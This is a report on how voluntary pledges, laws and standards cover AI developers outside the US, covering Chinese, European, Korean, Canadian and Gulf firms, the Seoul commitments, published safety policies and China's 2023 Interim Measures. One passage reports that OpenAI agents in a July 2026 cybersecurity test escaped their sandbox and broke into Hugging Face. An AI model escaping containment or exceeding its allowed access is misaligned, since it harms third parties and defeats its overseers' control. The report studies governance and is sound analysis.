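# How international AI governance treats developers outside the United States

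## Who develops advanced AI outside the United States, and what it means for rules to cover them

Artificial intelligence governance is the set of laws, company pledges, technical standards and international agreements with which governments and companies try to steer the development and use of AI. Since 2023, much of it has dealt with frontier models, general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. A handful of American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, trained most of the models that the drafters of these measures had in mind. Organisations in China, Europe, Canada, South Korea and the Gulf also train capable general-purpose models, and a rule that does not cover them leaves part of the technology ungoverned. The size of that part is hard to state because it depends on whether one counts models, computing power or capability.

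The developer of a model is the organisation that trains it, and a non-US developer is one headquartered outside the United States. European Union law instead uses the term "provider" for the party that places the model on the market, which is often but not always the developer.

### The developers

China has by far the largest group of advanced AI developers outside the United States. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), institutions based in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, compared with 35 in China and 13 in the rest of the world. Private companies produced 91% of the total.

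| Country | Developer | What it is | Model (release) or model family |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | DeepSeek | AI company | V4.1-Flash-1017 (October 2026) |
| China | Alibaba | e-commerce and cloud company | Qwen4-Max (November 2026) |
| China | Tencent | owner of WeChat | Hy4 (November 2026) |
| China | Moonshot | AI company | Kimi K3 (by August 2026) |
| China | Z.ai, formerly Zhipu | AI company | GLM-5.3 (by August 2026) |
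| China | MiniMax | AI company | MiniMax M family |
| China | ByteDance | founder of TikTok | Doubao family |
| China | Xiaomi | phone and car maker | MiMo family |
| France | Mistral | AI company | Mistral Medium family |
| Canada | Cohere | AI company | Command family |
| South Korea | Naver | search company | HyperCLOVA X family |
| South Korea | LG | electronics group | EXAONE family |
| South Korea | Samsung | electronics group | Gauss family |
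| United Arab Emirates | Technology Innovation Institute (TII) | state research institute | Falcon family |
| United Arab Emirates | G42 | technology group | Jais family |

Any such list is out of date within weeks. DeepSeek's release list has five new models or versions between late April and mid-October 2026. Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek Pushes Out Updated AI Model It Says is Faster, Leaner* (2026) reported that the company advertised the last of them as completing tasks faster and giving shorter answers than the previous month's version.

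The third column of the table matters for regulation because foreign regulators have more leverage over companies that sell other products abroad. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax earn their money mainly from their models, whereas Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Xiaomi also sell cloud services, apps, games or phones, many of them abroad. Mistral and Cohere are much smaller than any of the last four but have good access to governments. France invited Mistral to the G7 summit in June 2026 alongside Anthropic and OpenAI, and Cohere's Aidan Gomez sits on a new UN-backed commission of executives and heads of state (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*).

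### Open weights

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model computes. *Open-weight models*, a collection by the research institute Epoch AI, uses "open-weight" for models whose weights are public. Anyone with suitable hardware can download such a model, run it and train it further. The training data and code usually stay private, so outsiders can adapt the model but not reproduce it. A closed model stays on servers its developer controls, and customers use it through an app or an API, an interface that lets other software send it requests.

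For a regulator, open-weight and closed models differ mostly in what the developer can do after release. The developer of a closed model can watch for abuse, cut off a customer or withdraw the product. According to the United Nations panel's comparison of release types, the developer of an open-weight model has "almost none" of this ability to mitigate misuse, since others can fine-tune the model for malicious ends without the developer seeing it. The panel rates closed developers' ability as the maximum available, "but currently insufficient". The developer's lack of control also makes open weights attractive to governments that dislike depending on foreign suppliers, because sensitive data can stay in the country and nobody can revoke access.

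Chinese and American companies both publish open-weight models, and some Chinese models are closed. In China, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai have all published the weights of leading models, but Alibaba has sold several of its Qwen models only through an API. In the United States, OpenAI has released an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, and Google has its Gemma series. Companies also change their policies. In August 2026 Alibaba announced that it would publish the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, a first for its top series. Three months later it offered the preview of Qwen4-Max by subscription only and gave no plan for opening it, according to the Korean outlet OhmyNews' *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지*. In the same season, however, Tencent published a preview of Hy4 under a permissive licence and promised to release the weights of the finished model.

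### How far behind the frontier

The usual measure of capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark scores into one number, on a scale that sets OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the most capable open-weight models had trailed the most capable closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January. For example, Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.6, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 three days later with 158.2. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached a higher score than Kimi's in November 2025, five months earlier. The error ranges around the two April scores overlap, so the size of any single gap is approximate.

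The four-month figure is the gap between open and closed models, regardless of country. Epoch AI compares Chinese and American models in a separate series, which runs from 2023 to December 2025. In that series, every model at the frontier is American, and Chinese models trail by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. Because the two figures cover different periods and group models differently, the difference between them does not show that China gained three months.

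By contrast, Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 says the performance gap between the two countries has "effectively closed", as Business Today (2026) reported, with Anthropic's best model 2.7% ahead in March 2026 and the lead changing hands several times since early 2025. Part of the disagreement is only about units. A lead of a few percent in score and a lead of several months can describe the same pair of models, and a percentage depends on where the scale starts. But the two sources do conflict over whether the lead changed hands, since Epoch's series never shows a Chinese model in front. When the differences are this small, the choice of tests decides the ranking. In the Stanford account, DeepSeek-R1 briefly matched the best American system in February 2025, while Epoch scores R1 at 139.3 and o3-mini, which OpenAI released eleven days after R1, at 141.0.

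The gap between models can depend on test conditions, even on a single benchmark. OhmyNews reported that on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 56.3 without tools and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash scored 36.8. With web search and code execution allowed, DeepSeek scored 63.9 and Claude 63.6. In October 2026, Epoch AI put the lag of open-weight models on cyber tasks at six to seven months, with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 the best of the open models. Models can also memorise published test answers, which the United Nations panel lists among the weaknesses of current evaluation. A lag of four to seven months is a fair summary for 2026, but only a rough one.

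A model that trails the leading American ones can still be useful and dangerous. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judged in August that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding tasks that had brought Anthropic its revenue. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes, published but not yet shipped to users, into working attacks on six releases of the browser for roughly $1,000 each. With a lag of half a year, governments have only six months between an American company reaching a dangerous capability and someone else having it, possibly as a free download, and few legislatures work that fast.

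Developers outside the United States and China seem to be further behind, although the evidence is thinner and older. In the Epoch AI series that ends in 2025, Mistral Medium 3, released that May, scored 134.9. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, released eight days earlier, scored 139.4, and OpenAI's o3, released in mid-April, scored 146.8.

### Computing power and compute thresholds

The American lead looks much larger in hardware. According to the United Nations panel, the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, China had 15% and all other countries had 10%. The supply chain is even more concentrated. Nvidia in the United States designs the chips, TSMC in East Asia makes the most advanced ones, and ASML in Europe builds the lithography machines. Each has at least 80% of the world market for its step.

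Chinese developers are short of chips and are trying to work around the shortage. On 16 November 2026 DeepSeek began limiting the length and number of free users' conversations because it lacked chips and data centres, according to OhmyNews' *중국 AI기업들, 미국 GPU로부터 독립하는 4가지 방식*. Three days later Alibaba's chief executive said the company was already training its next model on chips from its subsidiary T-Head, but did not disclose the scale. Chinese models are still attracting users despite the shortage. In the third week of November, they held seven of the top ten places on OpenRouter, a service that passes software developers' requests to whichever model they choose, and accounted for 89% of the tokens, the word fragments used to measure usage. These figures cover only OpenRouter's traffic, which excludes services bought directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

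Computing power also enters the law through a second quantity, the amount of calculation that goes into training one model. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. A common approximation for language models is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,

where only those parameters count that are active for each token. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B has 235 billion parameters but uses 22 billion at a time, and Alibaba trained it on about 36 trillion tokens. Six times 22 billion times 36 trillion gives about 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is also the estimate in Epoch AI's data.

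A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a law's duties begin. Lawmakers have set thresholds at 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. Thresholds are attractive because a developer can calculate the compute before training starts, without waiting for tests of the finished model. But compute is only a stand-in for capability, and developers differ in how much capability they get from it. Epoch AI estimates 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 5.8 × 10²⁴ for Kimi K2.5. Its estimate for GPT-5, which it labels speculative, is 6.6 × 10²⁵, about sixteen times DeepSeek's, for a score three and a half points higher. An equally speculative estimate puts Alibaba's Qwen3-Max at 1.5 × 10²⁵. A threshold of 10²⁵ would then cover Qwen3-Max but not DeepSeek-V3.2, which scores about the same or slightly better.

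The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), to which staff of Alibaba Cloud, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and MiniMax contributed, defines frontier AI by its capabilities and expressly sets no fixed threshold for parameters or training compute. This definition adapts as the technology changes, and it does not exempt a capable model because it was trained efficiently. But someone has to measure the capabilities and decide which models qualify, and a developer may not know in advance whether its next model will.

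### Why "non-US" is an untidy label

Google DeepMind is based in London but owned by Alphabet, an American company. Epoch AI listed DeepMind's Gemini models under both the United States and the United Kingdom in its data ending in 2025, and under the United States alone in its 2026 data. Either classification is defensible. DeepMind is a non-US developer by headquarters, but the American label is more informative for most questions of control, because Alphabet can decide what DeepMind releases and is subject to American law.

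Developers may also train their models outside their home country. TII, which belongs to the government of Abu Dhabi, trained its Falcon 180B model in 2023 on chips rented from Amazon's cloud. G42 and its partners trained the Arabic-language model Jais the same year on a supercomputer in California. Statistics by location credit computing power to the country where the machines stand, so the 75% and 15% shares show where clusters are but are a weaker guide to whose models run on them. Renting also makes developers dependent on their suppliers, which gives a government with authority over the cloud company or the chip exporter some influence over a developer headquartered outside its jurisdiction.

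Users can also get a Chinese model from a company that isn't Chinese. Some of Epoch AI's evaluation results for Kimi K2.5 come from a copy hosted by Fireworks, and some for GLM-4.7 come from a copy hosted by Together. Both hosts are American companies. Their American customers may use a Chinese model every day without dealing with the organisation that trained it.

### Four questions to ask of any rule

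When a government or an industry body announces that an agreement covers the world's leading AI developers, the word "covers" can mean several things. It helps to put four questions to each pledge, law or treaty proposal, one developer at a time:

1. Does the text apply to this developer?
2. Has the developer accepted it?
3. Has the developer done what the text requires?
4. Can anyone make it do so?

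Whether a developer has accepted a rule, whether the rule applies to it, and whether it complies are largely separate questions. A voluntary pledge applies only to those who sign it, and a company may sign and then do nothing. A law can apply to a company without its agreement. A law with extraterritorial scope is meant to bind companies established outside the territory of the state that made it, so it may apply to a firm in Hangzhou that has never acknowledged it. A company may also meet a standard it never accepted, because a domestic regulator or a large customer requires the same thing.

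Coverage is the share of relevant developers, or of their computing power or capability, to which an instrument applies. The result depends heavily on which of these is measured. A treaty that bound every developer in the United States and nobody else would cover 59 of the 107 notable models in the United Nations panel's count for 2025, or 55%. It would cover about 75% of the computing power in the largest clusters, if the location of the machines is used as a proxy for the nationality of their users. It would also cover every leading model in Epoch AI's record of the frontier from 2023 to 2025. Someone who thinks American rules are sufficient will prefer the last figure, while someone who thinks they are futile will prefer the first. Adding China would raise the first two figures to 88% and 90%, which is why so much of the argument about international rules is about China.

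A rule is enforceable if some authority can make the developers it covers comply. Fines work on companies with assets or sales in the authority's territory, and bans work where the authority can block an app or a sale. A state that controls chips or cloud services can withhold them. Most of this is easy for the developer's home government, but for a foreign government it depends on how much the developer wants access to its market.

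Releasing a model's weights openly weakens all of these means. An authority can order the developer to take the model down, but copies that others have already downloaded will keep working even if the developer complies. The authority can then act only on the developer's next model and on the companies that host the current one.

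## 2023 and 2024: company pledges, from the White House to Seoul

Governments began with voluntary pledges from companies. In July 2023 the Biden White House announced that seven American companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had accepted eight commitments on generative AI. Eight more companies joined in September, among them Cohere of Toronto and Stability AI of London, and Apple followed in July 2024. Only two of the 16 signatories were non-US developers, and none came from Asia or the European Union.

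### The White House commitments

The signatories promised to red-team their models (attack them to find weaknesses) with help from outsiders, share information about risks with one another and with governments, protect the weights of unreleased models, and reward people who report flaws. They also promised to label AI-generated audio and images, publish what their models can and cannot do, study risks to society, and use AI against problems such as climate change and cancer. The promises would last until regulation on the same subjects came into force.

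The White House commitments covered different models in each of the two rounds. According to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the July text applied only to models more powerful than the industry frontier at the time, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company behind the leaders could have released a model far better than its last one without the commitments applying to it. In September, when Cohere and Stability AI joined, the White House changed the wording to cover any model more powerful than the signatory's own best. The new wording suited developers that were catching up, which at the time included nearly all those outside the United States.

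The White House set up no way to check whether the companies kept their commitments, so Wang and colleagues did it themselves. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, each taken from the original text, and answered them using what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on about three quarters of the 480 answers, and the team settled the rest by discussion. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Cohere scored 43% and Stability AI 37%.

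A low score can mean that a company did nothing or that it acted without disclosing it. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish information. The ambiguity matters most for the security of model weights, where 11 of the 16 companies scored zero, including Cohere and Stability AI. Some disclosure is evidently possible, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each scored two thirds on this commitment, though a company may have good reasons not to describe its security measures.

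Nationality explains little of the variation in scores. The six highest scores all belong to members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023 and that Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. They averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the ten other signatories. Cohere and Stability AI averaged 40%, about the same as the American companies outside the Forum. The first seven signatories also outscored the later ones. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the first group's business better, noting that some later signatories had promised to guard model weights although they hardly develop models.

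### The Forum, Bletchley Park and the G7 code

The Forum's members are still all American. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) lists the same six companies. Under a 2025 agreement, they warn one another about flaws that could compromise a model's safety, attempts to break into models, and newly observed capabilities that could do large-scale harm. In February 2026 the Forum said that members had shared such information, but not which companies or what kinds of incident were involved, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card on nine large developers from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. When Anthropic reports a weakness under the agreement, OpenAI learns of it, but the agreement does not provide for telling Mistral or Moonshot, even if their models have the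 same weakness.

Britain invited a wider range of companies to the first AI Safety Summit, which it hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The official list of participants included Alibaba and Tencent, as well as Mistral, Cohere, Stability AI, Naver and Samsung. Attending did not commit the companies to anything, and neither Alibaba nor Tencent signed the company pledge at the next summit, in Seoul.

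In 2023 the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, wrote the Hiroshima code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Its 11 points cover matters such as risk management, data protection and transparency. Companies did not sign it, unlike the White House commitments. Instead, since February 2025 they have been able to answer a questionnaire on seven areas of safety and governance, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, publishes the answers in full.

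By June 2026, three of the nine developers in the Future of Life Institute's index had filed a substantive report: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which the index groups under its American owner. The other two American developers, Meta and xAI, had filed none. Neither had the three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, or the only European one, Mistral. This count leaves out any smaller or more specialised companies outside the index that have reported. The institute notes that the Chinese developers come from outside the G7, which is a fair reason for ignoring a G7 code. That reason does not apply to Mistral, because France is a member.

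### What companies promised at Seoul

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, matter more for non-US developers than any of these pledges. Chinese and Gulf companies signed them alongside American ones, and the commitments required each signatory to publish a specific document by a set date, so anyone can check which companies did.

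A frontier safety policy is a developer's published plan stating which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model has them. The idea came from the United States, where Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023 after developing it with METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities. Zhang and colleagues trace the general form to the analyst Holden Karnofsky, who described "if-then commitments", under which protections Y must be in place if a model has capability X. This form is attractive because people who disagree about whether or when a model will reach X can still agree on what should happen if it does.

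The Seoul text, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces from the official version, has eight numbered commitments. The first four are the core:

1. Assess the risks of frontier models before deploying them and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
2. Set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless the company mitigates them, explain how it chose them, and monitor how close each model is.
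3. Describe the measures that will keep risks below the thresholds, including security for unreleased weights.
4. Lay down what happens if a model reaches a threshold. In the extreme, a company must "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it cannot bring the risk down.

The other four commitments cover investment in safety methods, internal responsibility, public transparency and the role of outsiders. Every signatory was to publish its policy by the next summit, which France held in February 2025.

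Each company sets its own thresholds. The text allows a company to define them by what a model can do, estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting where the model is used. Two signatories can therefore set very different thresholds and both comply. In a statement accompanying the announcement, the Beijing researcher Yi Zeng asked for thresholds that work together across companies and countries, but the text does not require this.

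Whatever outside supervision the text provides falls to each company's "home government", meaning the government of the country where the company has its headquarters. Companies are to consult that government on thresholds where appropriate, and to share details they cannot publish with it or other trusted parties. The home government is the United States for OpenAI and China for Z.ai. The British and South Korean governments, which had collected the signatures, gave themselves no right to any information from the companies. The thresholds should also be consistent with international agreements that the home government has joined, but governments had joined few of these. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists the leaders of ten countries and the European Union as those behind the summit's main declaration, and the leaders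 of China and the United Arab Emirates are not among them.

The definition of frontier AI is another weak point. The commitments apply to general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Read literally, this exempts any developer that trails the leaders by a few months, which describes almost every developer outside the United States. The September 2023 wording of the White House commitments had avoided this problem by using the company's own best model as the comparison. A literal reading would make most non-US signatures meaningless, but the signatories did not present them that way. In the UK government's press release announcing the pledge, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), Z.ai's chief executive Peng Zhang called robust safety measures imperative, and G42's technology chief spoke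 of "committing to rigorous safety frameworks and transparent governance".

The fourth commitment matters most for developers that publish their weights. The same press release quotes the head of TII promising to keep releasing its language models openly. An open-weight developer cannot recall a model, so it has to complete its assessment before release, but the text has no separate rule for this case.

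Nor does it provide for an inspector, a complaints procedure or a penalty. A company that missed the deadline faced criticism and nothing else.

### Who signed

Sixteen companies signed in May 2024. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The other seven were Cohere from Canada, Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and TII from the United Arab Emirates, and Z.ai from China.

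Four more companies joined on 7 February 2025, days before the French summit: Nvidia and the coding company Magic from the United States, and MiniMax and 01.AI from China. The regulatory news service MLex (2025) treated the larger Chinese presence as the main news. All four promised to publish a policy by the following week. Magic already had one, but the other three did not.

With these additions, nine of the 20 signatories are non-US developers, compared with two of 16 on the White House list. The British government claimed in its press release that the original 16 represented the world's most significant AI companies. That was an exaggeration even in 2024, and it has become less true since. Eight of the 15 leading non-US developers listed in this report's opening section signed. Six of them are based outside China, where only LG did not sign. The other two, Z.ai and MiniMax, are Chinese,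 but six other Chinese developers did not sign: DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, Moonshot, ByteDance and Xiaomi. Some of these were little known abroad in May 2024, but Alibaba and Tencent had attended the Bletchley Park summit.

LG signed a separate business pledge, which the South Korean science ministry presented on the second day of the Seoul summit. The Asia Business Daily's *Commitment to Responsible AI Development" ... Global AI Companies' 'Seoul Business Pledge'* names LG AI Research, Kakao, SK Telecom and KT among the signatories, together with Naver, Samsung, Cohere and several American companies. They promised to work with AI safety institutes and to help people identify AI-generated content. This pledge is much less demanding than the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and a company described as having "signed the Seoul pledge" may have signed only this one.

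In December 2024, several of the Chinese companies absent from the Seoul commitments accepted safety commitments at home through a state-backed industry alliance. Unlike the Seoul commitments, these did not require a policy with risk thresholds.

### Who published a policy

METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, included 12 published policies in December 2025.

| Country | Published a frontier safety policy | Did not |
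|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | IBM, Inflection |
| China | none | 01.AI, MiniMax, Z.ai |
| South Korea | Naver | Samsung |
| United Arab Emirates | G42 | TII |
| Canada | Cohere | none |
| France | none | Mistral |

IBM and Samsung are borderline cases. IBM summarised its existing rules for managing AI, and Samsung published a safety framework for AI that runs on its own devices. METR counts neither document as a policy for severe risks. The other six companies in the right-hand column had published nothing comparable. An earlier version of METR's list, from March 2025, listed Nvidia among the companies without a policy, so at least one signatory published its policy after the deadline.

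Among the non-US developers, Naver had a policy early. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) dates Naver's policy to 2024, well before the deadline, and G42's to 2025.

Mistral and Z.ai, whose missing policies matter most, did not publish them after the February 2026 summit in New Delhi. The Future of Life Institute collected evidence until 3 June 2026, more than three months after the summit, and recorded both companies as signatories without a published policy. DeepSeek and Alibaba still had not signed. The Seoul pledge is the only summit pledge among the voluntary commitments tracked in the institute's index. For 01.AI, MiniMax, Samsung and TII, the latest evidence is the December 2025 list.

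Mistral has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which companies send a similar document to the EU's AI Office. It may therefore have given its regulator a policy that the public cannot read. That would be better than having no policy, but Mistral promised at Seoul to publish one.

Z.ai has given a reason for withholding a related plan. In a company survey that the Future of Life Institute (2025) published in July 2025, Z.ai said it had an internal plan for keeping artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, under control. It preferred not to release the plan because its models had not reached that level. The question was about AGI, not the Seoul policy, so this may not be why the Seoul policy is missing. It would be a poor defence if it were, because a frontier safety policy is supposed to exist before the capability does,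 so that others can judge the plan while there is time to change it. Z.ai is also no longer far from the frontier, as GLM-5.3's results on cyber tasks show.

### Are the Chinese companies outliers?

Zhang and colleagues, who work mostly at Chinese universities, report that none of the three Chinese signatories had published a policy. They add that the problem is not specific to China, since eight of the 20 signatories had not published one. Both statements are correct and rest on METR's December list, but they suggest different conclusions, and the small numbers limit what either can support.

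Suppose that the eight missing policies had fallen on the 20 signatories at random. The probability that all three Chinese companies would be among the eight is

(8/20) × (7/19) × (6/18) ≈ 0.05.

Chance is therefore a poor explanation, and someone who stops here will conclude that Chinese companies are unusually unreliable. But six of the eight defaulters are among the nine non-US signatories. If those six had fallen at random within that group, the probability of all three Chinese companies being among them would be

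(6/9) × (5/8) × (4/7) ≈ 0.24.

A one-in-four event needs no special explanation. Giving IBM and Samsung credit for their lesser documents lowers the figures to about 0.02 and 0.12, which somewhat strengthens the case against the Chinese companies. However, signatories don't act at random, and three companies are weak evidence for any statement about a country.

The difference is sharper between American companies and everyone else. Nine of the 11 American signatories published a policy, compared with three of the nine others. Much of this gap comes from the Frontier Model Forum, whose six members all published. Outside the Forum, American companies did little better than signatories that were neither American nor Chinese, with three of five publishing compared with three of six. None of the three Chinese companies published a policy, and neither did Mistral, the only signatory from the European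 Union.

The results of the White House audit were similar. The Forum's members again scored higher, and the two non-US companies scored about the same as the US companies outside the Forum. Companies that did well on one pledge did not always do well on the other. IBM had the highest White House score of any company outside the Forum, 53%, but published no proper policy after Seoul, while Cohere scored lower and did publish one.

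There are reasons to expect such a pattern apart from good faith. Anthropic and OpenAI had adopted their policies in 2023, before the Seoul pledge, so it required little new work from them. A smaller company had to start from nothing. The Forum also publishes technical guidance on writing and applying these policies, which Wang and colleagues note is partly meant to help companies meet voluntary commitments. Outsiders can read the guidance, but members helped shape it. These reasons don't excuse Z.ai or Mistral, which had enough staff to write such a document. Naver wrote one within months.

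The Future of Life Institute's broader safety grades do not divide clearly along national lines. Its panel of seven experts, five of them at universities in Britain, Canada or the United States and one in Beijing, failed three developers overall: xAI from the United States, DeepSeek from China and Mistral from France, which came last. Two Chinese companies, Z.ai and Alibaba, ranked above xAI, although the institute attributes the Chinese companies' results largely to Chinese regulation rather than their own initiative. Z.ai also answered the institute's survey, unlike xAI and Mistral.

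In the index's grades for safety policies, Z.ai, which signed the Seoul pledge, and Alibaba, which did not, both received a D-minus. Mistral, which signed, and DeepSeek, which did not, both received an F. Signing made no visible difference among these four companies, which raises doubts about the Seoul approach, though four companies are too few to settle whether it works.

### What the published policies contain

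A company can publish a policy that contains very little. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the 12 documents on nine elements, such as capability thresholds, security for model weights and conditions for stopping deployment or development. Only six policies include all nine, five of them from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, and the sixth from G42.

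G42's policy names two dangers to monitor, biological weapons and cyberattacks. One of its thresholds is a model that would enable someone with only introductory knowledge of biology to develop a biological weapon. SaferAI, a French group that specialises in risk management, co-wrote the policy, as its founder Campos (2025) mentioned in a talk, *The EU Code of Practice*. A developer without a large safety team can evidently get a complete policy by asking for help.

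Naver's policy has five of the nine elements. It covers loss of control and misuse, such as for biochemical weapons, and includes conditions for halting deployment. METR found no capability thresholds in it, no measures to secure model weights and no conditions for halting development.

Cohere's policy has four elements and is the only one of the 12 without conditions for halting either deployment or development. It covers malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code, which are real harms but not the catastrophic ones that the Seoul text mainly addressed. Cohere had been open about this preference at Seoul, where its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, welcomed the growing attention to disinformation, data security and bias, and wanted companies to concentrate on the risks most likely to cause problems. Those priorities are defensible for a company that sells to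 businesses and trails the frontier, but they are hard to reconcile with a promise to say when the company would refuse to develop or deploy a model at all.

The missing capability thresholds do not in themselves breach the Seoul text, because it lets companies define thresholds in other ways. The missing conditions for stopping are more serious, and American companies have gaps here too. METR found no conditions for halting development in the policies of Amazon and xAI, and none for halting deployment in those of Magic and Nvidia.

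Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the same 12 policies more severely, on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%. The researchers work at SaferAI, which had helped to write G42's policy, one of those they graded. They assessed only what the companies promised, not what they did, and found the promises too vague to tell whether a company had kept them. Many policies, for example, commit the company only to "consider" a pause, without specifying when it must pause or who decides.

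Companies have since weakened some of their stronger promises. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic, in its February 2026 revision, dropped its commitment to pause development when its safety measures are inadequate. The company cited collective action problems, meaning that a pause by one developer achieves little if others carry on. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or withdrawn promises to pause on their own, and that some of them now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The Seoul text permits companies to change their approach if they publish their reasons, so a revision is not automatically a breach, though abandoning the promise to stop comes close to one.

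Missing signatories matter more when promises are conditional. A developer that will pause only if its rivals do can justify continuing by pointing to DeepSeek and Alibaba, which never signed, and to Z.ai and Mistral, which signed but have not published when they would stop.

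## 2023 to 2026: China's own rules and pledges for its developers

Neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba signed the Seoul commitments, but in China both must complete a security assessment before launching a public chatbot, and the authorities can suspend the service if it breaks the rules. American federal law has no comparable requirement. However, Chinese regulators designed the assessment mainly to control what models generate, and it includes little about weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, the usual subjects of a frontier safety policy.

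### The Interim Measures of 2023

China's main national regulation for chatbots and similar products is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, issued it with six other agencies, and it took effect on 15 August 2023. According to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*, which draws on Reuters, companies delayed chatbots for months while the CAC finished the regulation, and released several major products once it was in force.

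The Measures apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China, whether through an app or an API. Providers must use lawfully obtained training data, get consent for personal information, handle complaints, and stop and report illegal output. They are also responsible for what their models generate, as if they had produced it themselves. The output must uphold "Core Socialist Values", which rules out incitement to subversion or separatism, along with terrorism, obscenity and false information.

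Article 17 also requires providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a formal review before release. An April 2023 draft would have required the assessment for every public generative AI service, as the Library of Congress (2023) noted. The final wording is narrower but still seems to cover any general-purpose chatbot, since such a chatbot can discuss politics with millions of people.

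To enforce these duties, inspectors can require a provider to explain its training data, labelling rules and algorithms and to give them technical help. Penalties come from older laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. Where those laws don't cover a violation, regulators can issue warnings or order corrections, and they must suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. If a service from abroad breaks the rules, the CAC can have other agencies take "technical measures" against it, which in practice means blocking it. The government can therefore make Chinese developers comply with these rules whether or not they have made any pledges.

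### What escapes the Measures

The rules exempt companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. They therefore do not cover models that a developer uses only internally or services sold only abroad. As a result, the first compulsory review comes at public release, when a model may already have been running inside the company for months.

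The gap is serious because unreleased models can do damage. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test escaped their sandbox, an environment meant to isolate them, and broke into the model-hosting platform Hugging Face. A Chinese developer running the same test on an unreleased model would not have needed an Article 17 assessment. It would have had to report the break-in, since Chinese rules from 2025 require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities. But Colville points out in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that those rules do not require anyone to tell the public.

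The Measures clearly cover DeepSeek's own chatbot and any public chatbot that a Chinese company builds on DeepSeek's open weights. It is unclear whether they cover merely posting the weights, because they regulate services and do not mention the publication of weights. Zhang and colleagues cite an article in *Science*, with co-authors from DeepSeek and Alibaba, that describes open-source exemptions as a prominent feature of China's approach. The question matters less for users abroad, because a company in Brazil, for example, can download the weights and retrain the model, and no Chinese assessment of the original service will apply to the result.

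### The numbers behind the assessment

The Measures set out what a model must not do, but not the thresholds for passing an assessment. Those come from National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), a standards body. In early 2024 it published a technical document, TC260-003, which SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes as a clear standard for the Article 17 assessment. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China then issued a national standard with the same purpose, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), numbered GB/T 45654-2025 and in effect since November 2025. The "T" marks a recommended standard, so a provider does not break the law simply by departing from it. But the standard expressly supports the filing and testing of public services, and a provider that ignores it will have a harder time showing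 that its model is safe. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, MiniMax and 01.AI helped draft the standard.

The checks run from the training data to the finished model:

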